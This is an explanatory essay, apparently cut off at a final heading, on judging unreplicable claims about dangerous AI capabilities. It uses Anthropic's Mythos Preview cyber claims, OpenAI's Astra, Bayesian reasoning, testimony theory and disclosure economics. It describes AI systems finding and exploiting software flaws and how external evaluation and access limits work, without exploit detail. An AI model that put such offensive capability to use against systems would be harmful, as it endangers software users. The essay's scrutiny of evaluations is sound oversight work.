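# When to Believe Claims About Dangerous AI Capabilities That Cannot Be Replicated

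## What replication supplies and what secrecy removes

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a specified thing under specified conditions. AI companies and governments make such claims about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a biological weapon. In most sciences, people check a claim through replication, in which people who did not run the original test repeat it with enough access to get a different answer. Developers of the most capable AI systems often deliberately prevent this by withholding the system, the test questions or the results, sometimes because publishing them could give the dangerous ability to anyone who wanted it. Outside readers then have to decide how far to believe a claim they cannot check.

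This situation arose on 7 April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic announced a large language model named Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). The company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and, as Fortune (2026) reported, to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later invited another 150, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

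Anthropic withheld most of the evidence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), a technical post that the company published the same day, said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, so it would be irresponsible to describe them. That left fewer than 1% for the public to examine. The post acknowledged that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify", and it included hash commitments, digital fingerprints of secret documents, so that people could later confirm that the documents had existed in April. The lack of patches was a good reason for secrecy, but a company that had found much less could have given the same reason.

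### What a replicator can catch

Fraud is the obvious worry. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. The motives differ, since both companies were hiding a danger and a developer that announces a dangerous capability is advertising one. But the remedy is much the same, which is to have someone outside the company do the testing.

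Honest error is probably more common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, records several mistakes that the company caught and that nobody outside it could have corrected. Its graders had marked some correct solutions to a public set of hacking exercises as wrong. In the first weeks of internal use, employees credited the model with several major research contributions of its own. When colleagues followed up, each contribution looked real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified.

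Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, in a test for which Anthropic gives a total of 250 trials. Luck does not produce a gap that large, but almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes are closer to two findings repeated many times than to 181 separate ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it used four distinct flaws against one for Opus 4.6. That is a real difference, but it rests on a much smaller count than 181, and chance matters when counts are small.

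Selective reporting is another problem, because a reader who sees only the successes cannot tell skill from persistence. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50. They add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because the run was one of about a thousand that together cost just under $20,000. With those totals, readers can weigh the success against the number of attempts. The authors' projection from a sample is weaker. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The authors infer that, if the pattern holds, the model has found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sends its highest-severity findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample of the thousands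 of reports.

The least visible problem is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do. When outside testers ran Mythos Preview against simulated computer networks, its performance was still rising at the largest computing budget they allowed, so their results are a minimum estimate of its ability. Results can also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version from the model's development, was tested, and different checkpoints can share one name. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reported the highest score across several checkpoints, and it ran the slower trials with human participants on an earlier one. Those are sensible ways to estimate the most a model can do, and Anthropic disclosed them. McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state the exact version, the safeguards active during the test and the number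 of runs, because small changes can alter what a score means. For example, OpenAI made a published multiple-choice biology test harder by converting it into an open-ended one.

How many of these problems remain depends on what the developer withholds. Without the model, outsiders can't rerun the test to check how chance or elicitation affected the result, although a reader with full transcripts could still spot a grading mistake or a hint from a human. Without the tasks, outsiders can't judge their difficulty or try a rival model on them. If the transcripts are missing too, only the developer knows how the model got its score. If the developer keeps even the results secret, all of the problems remain.

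Replication seems to be uncommon in AI safety research even when results are public, so secrecy alone does not explain its absence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values, and found none that cited an independent replication, an audit or an external test of its main claim. This was a pilot with one coder, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%.

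### Degrees of access

Many arrangements fall between releasing a model publicly and merely asserting what it can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a developer can grant or refuse: access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

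| What outsiders receive | What they can check | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, tasks and transcripts | Nearly everything, including the effect of different prompting | That the public version is the one in the claim |
| White-box access for chosen evaluators | Whether deeper elicitation changes the result | For everyone else, the evaluators' competence and honesty |
| Black-box access for chosen evaluators | Whether the model succeeds on the evaluators' own tasks | That more time or another checkpoint would not change the answer |
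| A detailed report without the model | Test design, denominators, internal consistency | That the runs happened as described |
| An announcement with chosen examples | The examples | How typical they are |
| A bare assertion | Nothing | The whole claim |

The top rungs of this ladder are not strictly in order. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, so an evaluator with private access to a version without those safeguards may learn more than the public learns from a full release.

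Different groups had different degrees of access to Mythos Preview. METR and Epoch AI, two organisations that measure AI capabilities, tested it before the announcement, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. The partners could use the model, but only for cybersecurity work. Everyone else had a long report and a few patched flaws. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) regard this as the most cooperative disclosure now available, but still count it as a failure of reproducibility, partly because Anthropic redacted key sections of its risk report.

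Their remedy is to tie the strength of a claim to the openness of its evidence. A claim backed by public materials would have ordinary scientific support, and one reviewed confidentially by outside experts would have strong but qualified support. A claim whose evidence no outsider may see could appear in a paper only as context. The proposal concerns claims that a model is safe enough, and it suits them well. It is less clear whether claims that a model is dangerous should meet the same bar, since wrongly dismissing a danger and wrongly believing in one do different amounts of harm.

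### One claim, five parts

The sentence "this model can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human" contains several claims, and evidence that settles one may have little bearing on the others.

The most basic claim is that the model found a flaw, and one good example is enough to support it. By patching the 27-year-old flaw, the maintainers of OpenBSD confirmed that it existed, but not that the model found it unaided. To establish that, a reader needs the transcript or the word of somebody who was present.

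A claim that a model does something reliably is a claim about its success rate, so failures count as much as successes. On CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Mythos Preview got one attempt at each task and scored 83%. That score is a proper success rate for reproducing known flaws from a description, but it does not transfer to finding unknown flaws without one. The OpenBSD figures (a thousand runs, which found the one most critical flaw and several dozen other findings) are a better guide to that.

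Comparing a new model with an earlier one requires giving both the same test under the same conditions. Mythos Preview looks like a solid improvement on CyberGym, where Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In the Firefox test, the ratio was 181 to 2 in Mythos Preview's favour. A reader who saw only the CyberGym result would think the improvement much smaller than one who saw only the Firefox result. The gap seems to be widest in exploitation, because Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 also found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked.

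The fourth part, that the model beats other tools at equal cost, is easy to skip. In FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. This is impressive, but it doesn't show what other methods would have found for the same money. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of several hundred runs on FFmpeg at roughly $10,000. To make the comparison, somebody would have to spend that much on each of human auditors, conventional tools and a rival company's model, and count the flaws each found.

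Harm in the world comes last and is furthest from anything a laboratory measures. The Firefox test left out some of a real browser's protections. The outside testers concluded that Mythos Preview could on its own attack small company networks with weak security, but noted that their simulations lacked many of the defences of real networks. The model failed on a simulation of industrial control systems. Harm also depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the AI system than with other available help. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This anecdote is striking, but it has no comparison group, and engineers at an AI company are not representative of criminals.

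### "Demonstrated" and "cannot rule out"

Developers also make a weaker kind of statement, that they cannot rule out a capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety policy. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had run more evaluations and now believed that Astra met the threshold. Only this second statement was a claim about what Astra could do, since the first described the state of OpenAI's evidence.

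The difference matters because "cannot rule out" becomes easier to say truthfully as tests get worse, and a company that ran no tests could say it of every model it owns. The statement is also hard to refute because, as Navaie stresses, showing that a system lacks an ability is a different task from showing that it has one. One success proves that the ability is present, while failures only narrow the possibilities. If a model fails all 250 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence, and an attacker who can make a thousand attempts does not need a higher rate. This bound holds only for the elicitation that the testers tried.

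Such statements have become common as models have outgrown the tests. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections against weapons-related misuse without having determined that the model required them. Of Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It found it "hard to be confident" whether any model passes its threshold for helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons. For Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than before. All of these statements express uncertainty, so they don't establish that the models are dangerous and give little assurance that they are safe.

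### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this on a common scale. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

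In an invented example, a reader gives a capability claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, before the developer announces anything. The reader thinks a developer of this kind would make such an announcement 60% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2, so the posterior odds are 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, or 1 to 2. The announcement therefore raises the probability from 20% to 1/3, or about 33%, which leaves the claim more likely false than true.

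The same arithmetic shows why replication is so valuable. Because no probability exceeds 1, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim were false. If half of all false claims would have led to the same announcement, the ratio is at most 2, however detailed or sincere the announcement is. Replication raises that limit because false claims tend to fail it. Suppose that only one false claim in twenty would survive an outside test and that nearly every true one would. The ratio for a claim that survives is then close to 20, which raises the reader's 20% to about 83%. A failed replication can also change the estimate greatly. If its ratio is one tenth, the reader's 20% falls to 2.4%.

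Each part of a claim also has its own likelihood ratio. A patched flaw has an enormous ratio for the claim that the flaw existed, but a ratio not far above 1 for the claim that the model would cause serious harm if criminals used it.

### Belief and action

Whether to act on a claim that has a 33% probability of being true also depends on the losses that acting would cause and prevent. Suppose a precaution causes a loss C and would prevent a loss L if the claim is true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the precaution is worth taking when the expected loss it prevents, p × L, exceeds C, or when p > C/L. If C is 5 and L is 200, in any common unit, the threshold is 5/200 = 2.5%. At 33%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of about 67, so a person can sensibly take it while thinking that the claim is probably false.

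In this example the announcement made no difference to the decision. At the original 20% the precaution already averted an expected loss of 40, so the reader should have taken it before the announcement. If the precaution costs 50, the threshold rises to 25%, and the announcement matters because it raises the probability from 20% to above 25%. The failed replication would lower the probability to 2.4%, just low enough that even the cheaper precaution would not be worth taking. Evidence is worth waiting for when it could move the probability across the threshold for the step being considered. Because the threshold depends on the step, a claim can be strong enough to justify a week of extra patching and far too weak to justify a law.

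OpenAI acted on this kind of reasoning in August, when it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It concluded that the model had crossed the threshold more than three weeks later. Anthropic took a similar precaution with its protections for Opus 4.

The formula makes precautions look better than they are in a few ways. It assumes that the precaution works, but one that averts only half the loss needs twice the probability to justify it, 5% instead of 2.5%. C has to include what people lose by going without the model, which may be a lot if the model also helps defenders find flaws. And L is usually a guess, so a claimant who can exaggerate the loss can push the threshold as low as they like. The rule itself can also change the probability. If governments or customers answer every alarming claim with something the claimant wants, such as attention,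 contracts or rules that hamper competitors, developers have a reason to make more alarming claims on thinner evidence, and the next reader should start from a probability lower than 20%.

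## What a developer's word is worth by itself

The likelihood ratio of 2 in the invented example depended on a guess about how often a developer would make the same announcement if the claim were false. Philosophers of testimony, who study when people are entitled to believe what others tell them, disagree about what such a guess can be based on.

### Witnesses and experts

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that our trust in testimony comes entirely from experience. People believe witnesses because they have usually found that reports match the facts, and they should believe less where the match has been poorer. He thought testimony was more suspect when the witnesses were few or "have an interest in what they affirm". A developer that keeps its evidence secret is often the only witness, and it usually has an interest. Testimony would deserve full confidence, in Hume's view, if the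 witnesses had a reputation to lose and the events were so public that a lie could not escape detection. A large AI company has a reputation to lose, but secrecy makes a lie less likely to be detected.

Unusual events need stronger testimony. Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony being false would be more miraculous than the event. By Bayes' rule, testimony makes a claim more likely than not only when its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim. The invented announcement would raise the probability of a claim that started at 1% to only about 2%.

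Hume saw that this caution can lead people to reject true reports. He describes an Indian prince who had never met with frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. Experience of cool weather would not have helped him much, because water turns solid at a single temperature rather than thickening gradually as it cools. Readers who judge a new AI model by its predecessors are in a similar position. Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox exploits, which gave little warning that Mythos Preview would produce 181. Readers can reasonably doubt a sudden jump that only the developer reports, but the jump may still have happened.

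Other philosophers propose that a plain assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, which holds until the hearer has a stronger reason against it. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman counts C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) among the works that take this view and explains the reasoning behind it. Nobody, adult or child, seems to have personally checked enough reports to show that testimony is generally reliable. If hearers had to do that first, they could justify very little of what they learn from others.

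For claims about dangerous AI, the two views differ less than they seem to, because a developer's commercial interest is the kind of reason that can override default trust. Goldman gives the example of someone sitting in a parked car with eyes closed, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener may believe the stranger, but not after looking up and seeing that the stranger is blindfolded. Secrecy similarly keeps outsiders from seeing whether a developer has good grounds for its claim. Default trust also doesn't help when a developer and a critic contradict each other, because the hearer cannot accept both claims.

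John Hardwig, in papers of 1985 and 1991, argued that laypeople rely on experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can still have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, much as a patient can trust a doctor whose treatments keep working. That reply matters here because secrecy puts other experts in the layperson's position. Scientists normally judge a colleague's claims partly by comparing them with what they know of the subject. Even a security researcher with twenty years' experience can't do this with a transcript that Anthropic has not released.

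### Five kinds of evidence about a speaker

Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Secrecy does the most damage to what outsiders can learn from arguments. A layperson can rarely check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can still learn from how a debate goes. If only one side can answer the other's objections, that side probably knows more. This test fails when one side can answer any objection by citing evidence nobody else may see. Outsiders can still check whether a developer's numbers are consistent and whether it reports its failures.

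Other people's agreement adds support for a claim only if they have seen the evidence. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second believer adds nothing if that person would be as likely to agree with the first whether the claim was true or false. A follower who agrees 80% of the time in either case contributes a likelihood ratio of 80/80 = 1. Much press coverage of Mythos Preview was agreement of this kind. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, quotes a *New York Times* column in which Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision not to release the model a "terrifying warning sign". Friedman was reacting to the announcement, so his column added no evidence for a reader who had already counted the announcement.

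Sceptics can also count the same evidence twice. Newport lists two separate findings against Anthropic. One is a test reported by the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, and the other is an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort. A reader commented that the chief executive had only been quoting Fort's experiment, in which case they are one finding.

Secrecy barely weakens credentials as evidence, since outsiders can usually find out who did the work. Credentials are good evidence of competence, but few people doubt that Anthropic's security researchers can recognise a software flaw. Their credentials do little to show whether Anthropic has described the results fairly.

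A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else about the expert, and secrecy about a model does not hide them. To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. If both groups studied equally good drugs, about a third of the company-sponsored reports that avoided an unfavourable conclusion would have reached one under a nonprofit sponsor. Companies might sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, so that assumption may be wrong, but the gap is large enough to justify asking who funded a study.

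Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. Outsiders can likewise check a secret capability claim if the developer eventually publishes enough information.

Goldman says these can help but will not settle every dispute. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects his framing of the problem, but agrees that laypeople are unlikely to succeed if they try to settle the experts' question themselves.

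### Why interested speakers convey less

Economists have studied what happens when an audience knows that a speaker has a stake in the outcome. Their starting point is cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make just as easily whether it is true or false. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the firm learns nothing. If the applicants wanted exactly the same outcome as the firm, they could tell the truth and the firm could believe them.

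Most cases lie in between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes them. A sender who knows some quantity sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If the sender would like a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose, exact reports are not believable, because the sender would always overstate the value. Rough reports can still be believable if the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the true value. As the two parties' interests diverge, fewer intervals are possible. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

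Suppose a capability's true strength is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants the audience to act as if it were 0.1 higher. Suppose also that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wants. Lecture slides from Columbia University use the same assumption about losses. At most two grades of claim can then be believable: "modest" for strengths below 0.3 and "strong" for those above. The audience responds to "modest" by acting on 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, and to "strong" by acting on 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants the audience to act on 0.4. Both responses are 0.25 away from that, so this developer has no reason to prefer either claim. Developers do better with "modest" if their model is below 0.3 and with "strong" if it is above.

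If the developer wanted to shift the audience by only 0.02, up to five grades would be possible. At 0.25 or more, only one would be possible, so every developer would say the same thing and the audience should ignore it.

In the example, "modest" covers less than a third of the range and "strong" covers the rest, so a speaker who gains from sounding impressive tells listeners less by saying "strong" than by saying "modest". If the speaker gains from sounding harmless instead, the more reassuring grade is the wider one and tells listeners less.

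AI developers can have a motive to overstate a model's capabilities or to understate them. An alarming claim about hacking may attract customers who want protection, impress investors, or encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A reassuring claim can clear a model for release or spare the developer the extra safeguards that a dangerous finding would require. A company can have both motives at once. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it stood to gain if readers thought the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws, and also if they thought it was not yet speeding up AI research. Readers therefore have to consider the company's interest in each claim separately.

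In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, discusses a friend's remark that nobody can separate real concern from fear used as marketing. Taken literally, this means that the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it makes the claim neither more nor less likely. Marcus concludes that governments need to oversee what companies release. That conclusion follows more readily than disbelief does, because somebody with the authority to inspect the model is more useful when the announcement is uninformative. Marcus's bet that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say" needs separate support.

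### What silence reveals

An announcement may also mention evidence that the developer could show but chooses not to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from the models Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A developer with genuine transcripts is in roughly this position if an outsider can check them.

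Silence then counts heavily against a developer. Suppose again that the evidence has a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If readers assumed that undisclosed evidence had the average strength, 0.5, every developer with stronger evidence would publish it. Only evidence between 0 and 0.5 would remain hidden, so readers would lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers with evidence above 0.25 would then publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until readers assumed that undisclosed evidence had a strength of 0.

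The unravelling argument depends on disclosure being free and on readers knowing that the speaker has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even though publishing it would not change what the firm earns. If a manager may have no forecast, investors cannot treat silence as the worst possible news. Informed managers exploit this "benefit of doubt" by keeping quiet as well (Duke University lecture notes, 2025). *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* also finds that unravelling can fail when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. A developer that publishes nothing about its model's skill in biology, for instance, may have found something worrying or may never have run the test.

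A legitimate reason for secrecy has the same effect as a chance that the manager knows nothing. Suppose that half of all evidence cannot be published for reasons that have nothing to do with its strength, such as a contract with a customer. The other half is free to publish, and developers publish it only if that earns more credit than silence. Readers cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart. Let *t* be the credit that they give to undisclosed evidence. The undisclosed pool then contains all of the restricted half, which averages 0.5, and the part of the free half that falls below *t*, which averages *t*/2. For readers to be right on average, *t* must equal the average of the pool:

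t = (½ × ½ + ½ × t × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Readers who valued the evidence at 0.5 would be ignoring the developers who use a plausible excuse to hide weak results, while those who valued it at 0 would be ignoring the developers whose excuse is real, who make up about 71% of silent developers in this example.

If a share *h* of evidence cannot be disclosed, the same calculation gives t = √h / (1 + √h), so *t* changes less than one might expect when good reasons to withhold evidence are rarer.

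| Share of evidence that cannot be published | Credit for undisclosed evidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.49 |

A speaker can also try to earn this benefit of the doubt over time. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) describes a model in which informed speakers sometimes conceal good news along with bad so that audiences become less suspicious when they say nothing. A developer that withholds the details of every cyber test, flattering or not, gives readers less reason to assume the worst about any one omission, but it can also hide bad results more easily.

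### When danger is the reason for silence

The figure of 0.41 is based on the assumption that the reason for secrecy is unrelated to the strength of the evidence. With dangerous capabilities the two are often connected, because the better a model is at attacking software, the more harm its transcripts could do. Suppose the chance that evidence is too dangerous to publish equals its strength, so evidence of strength 0.9 has a 90% chance. Half of all evidence is still unpublishable. But if developers withhold only what they must, the withheld evidence has an average strength of 0.67 and the published evidence 0.33, so the fact that a developer withheld its evidence now supports the claim.

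A developer can exploit this by bluffing. If it has harmless evidence of strength 0.2, it gets a credit of 0.2 by publishing it, or 0.67 by calling it too dangerous to publish. If every developer bluffs whenever that would raise its credit, and readers know this, the credit for withheld evidence falls to about 0.48. Under these conditions, the credit cannot exceed 0.5, the average for all evidence, however closely danger correlates with strength. Developers would publish only evidence stronger than the credit for withholding it, so the published evidence would always average more than the withheld evidence, and the withheld evidence could not average more than 0.5.

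Withholding evidence therefore supports a claim only if enough developers are honest about their reasons. In this example, it supports the claim if fewer than 80% would bluff. If half would bluff, withheld evidence is worth about 0.55.

A developer gives some evidence of honesty when it publishes weak results that it could have hidden. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that the model's rate of full success in the Firefox test fell from 72% to 4.4% after the company removed the two flaws behind most of its successes. A bluffing developer would have had little reason to publish the 4.4% figure. This makes Anthropic somewhat more credible, though a sophisticated bluffer might also make small concessions to protect a larger claim.

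The same system card makes a reassuring claim that Anthropic could not support in public. Mythos Preview's general capabilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, though the estimate depended on the choice of benchmarks and on few data points. If AI systems had caused the improvement, that would have suggested that AI was accelerating its own development. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and the people involved confirmed in interviews that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the research details were sensitive.

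Danger explains secrecy about unpatched flaws, but not this secrecy. A valuable research method is worth hiding from competitors whether a human or an AI system devised it, so Anthropic's secrecy is almost no evidence of which did. The remaining evidence is the word of employees, passed on by their employer. The researchers may have preferred to credit themselves, and the company had an interest in the reassuring answer, that humans devised the method. Outsiders could check one part of Anthropic's argument, that the AI models available during the research belonged to an earlier and less capable generation, because the public had used some of those models.

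The system card also describes a survey of 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time. The reassuring result is therefore only a prediction. Anthropic's candor about this helps readers see how little support the prediction has, but it does not add to that support.

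### The case for discounting almost everything

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Newport proposed that people should "almost entirely discount" any claim by an AI company until somebody has independently verified it.

He first argues that the ability was not new. He cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Anthropic had already said that its staff used Opus 4.6 to find over 500 previously unknown flaws. This is a fair objection to coverage that treated the ability as sudden, but it also makes Anthropic's claim easier to believe. A reader who knows that one model found hundreds of flaws should be less surprised to hear that its successor found thousands.

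Newport then argues that the measured improvement was modest, calling Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym "solid incremental progress". But the share of failed tasks fell by about half, so even this benchmark allows a less modest reading. Newport also took both scores, along with the figure of 500 flaws, from Anthropic. His rule would have readers discount these numbers, yet much of his argument for the rule depends on them.

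His outside evidence does not have that problem. Philo Groves, a security researcher, noted that protections were missing from the Firefox test and that the attack built on flaws Opus had discovered. Fort tested eight cheap, openly available models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight detected it. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, concluded that nobody needed Mythos to find the vulnerabilities. If small models can do the same work, Anthropic's claim that its model is exceptional looks much weaker.

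The best reply came from a commenter on Newport's essay, who pointed out that Aisle, the company behind Fort's experiment, had given the small models the vulnerable piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Aisle itself described the results in its report as an upper bound on what those models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The search is a large part of the work. Anthropic's OpenBSD result, for example, took about a thousand runs. Aisle argued that well-designed software around a model would narrow the search in the same way, but the commenter objected that Aisle had not demonstrated this. The experiment shows that small models can recognise the flaw when someone points them to the right place, but not whether they would have found it on their own.

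Newport's remaining premise concerns motive. He borrows a comparison between Anthropic's announcements and the yearly launch of a slightly improved iPhone, with "existential dread" as the product. This is a popular form of the cheap-talk argument, and it is his best argument because it doesn't rely on Anthropic's figures. It justifies treating the announcement as uninformative, which would leave a reader who began at 20% still at 20%, not lower. Newport also suggests that Mythos might be better understood as Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a handful of benchmarks, but that is another claim about capability and needs its own evidence.

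The rule is sensible for the claim that Mythos Preview surpasses all but the most skilled humans, which outsiders had little means of testing in April, but it is too harsh on a claim that the model found a particular flaw in a particular program, because the program's maintainers can look at the code and expose a false report. If a developer never allows independent verification, a reader who follows the rule never moves from the starting probability, even if the claim is true. The reader can still act, since a precaution that takes little money or effort can be worth taking even at that probability.

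## Agreement among independent evaluators

Anthropic's claims received some independent verification. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Both concluded that the model was a real advance in the ability to attack computer systems. People tend to believe a claim more when several investigators reach it separately, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the investigators are.

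### How agreement adds up

Suppose an evaluator would confirm 80% of true capability claims and 20% of false ones. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a reader who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true should raise that to 50%. If three such evaluators confirm the claim and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the reader should go from 20% to 94%. But if all three analysed the same dataset, the second and third reports would have matched the first whether or not the claim was true. The combined ratio is then still 4, and the reader should stay at 50%.

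Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the evaluators' results are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. This means that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one evaluator's result from hearing another's. Good evaluators often agree because they are all detecting the same ability, which is compatible with this condition. The condition fails when something would make them agree even if the claim were false, such as a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the model's training data.

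Even a small chance of shared error makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose that every evaluator would confirm the same 5% of false claims, and that each still confirms 20% of false claims overall. Each must then confirm about 16% of the remaining false claims. The probability that all three confirm a false claim is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16³, or about 0.054, while the probability that all three confirm a true one is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5 instead of 64, and it raises the reader's probability that the claim is true to 70% instead of 94%. The ratio can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however many more evaluators of this kind agree.

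A related formula applies when evaluators measure a quantity and somebody averages the results. Suppose that *n* evaluators are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Shared errors do not cancel in the average, so its variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The average is then only as precise as one taken from this many independent measurements:

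n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 carry the information of 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Number of evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding fifteen evaluators to the original five gains almost nothing. Lowering the correlation to 0.1, perhaps by finding people who use different methods, more than doubles the evidential value of the original five. Nobody can estimate the correlation from agreement alone, because a true claim and a shared mistake both produce agreement. Estimating it requires cases where the right answer later became known.

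### One source behind a hundred reports

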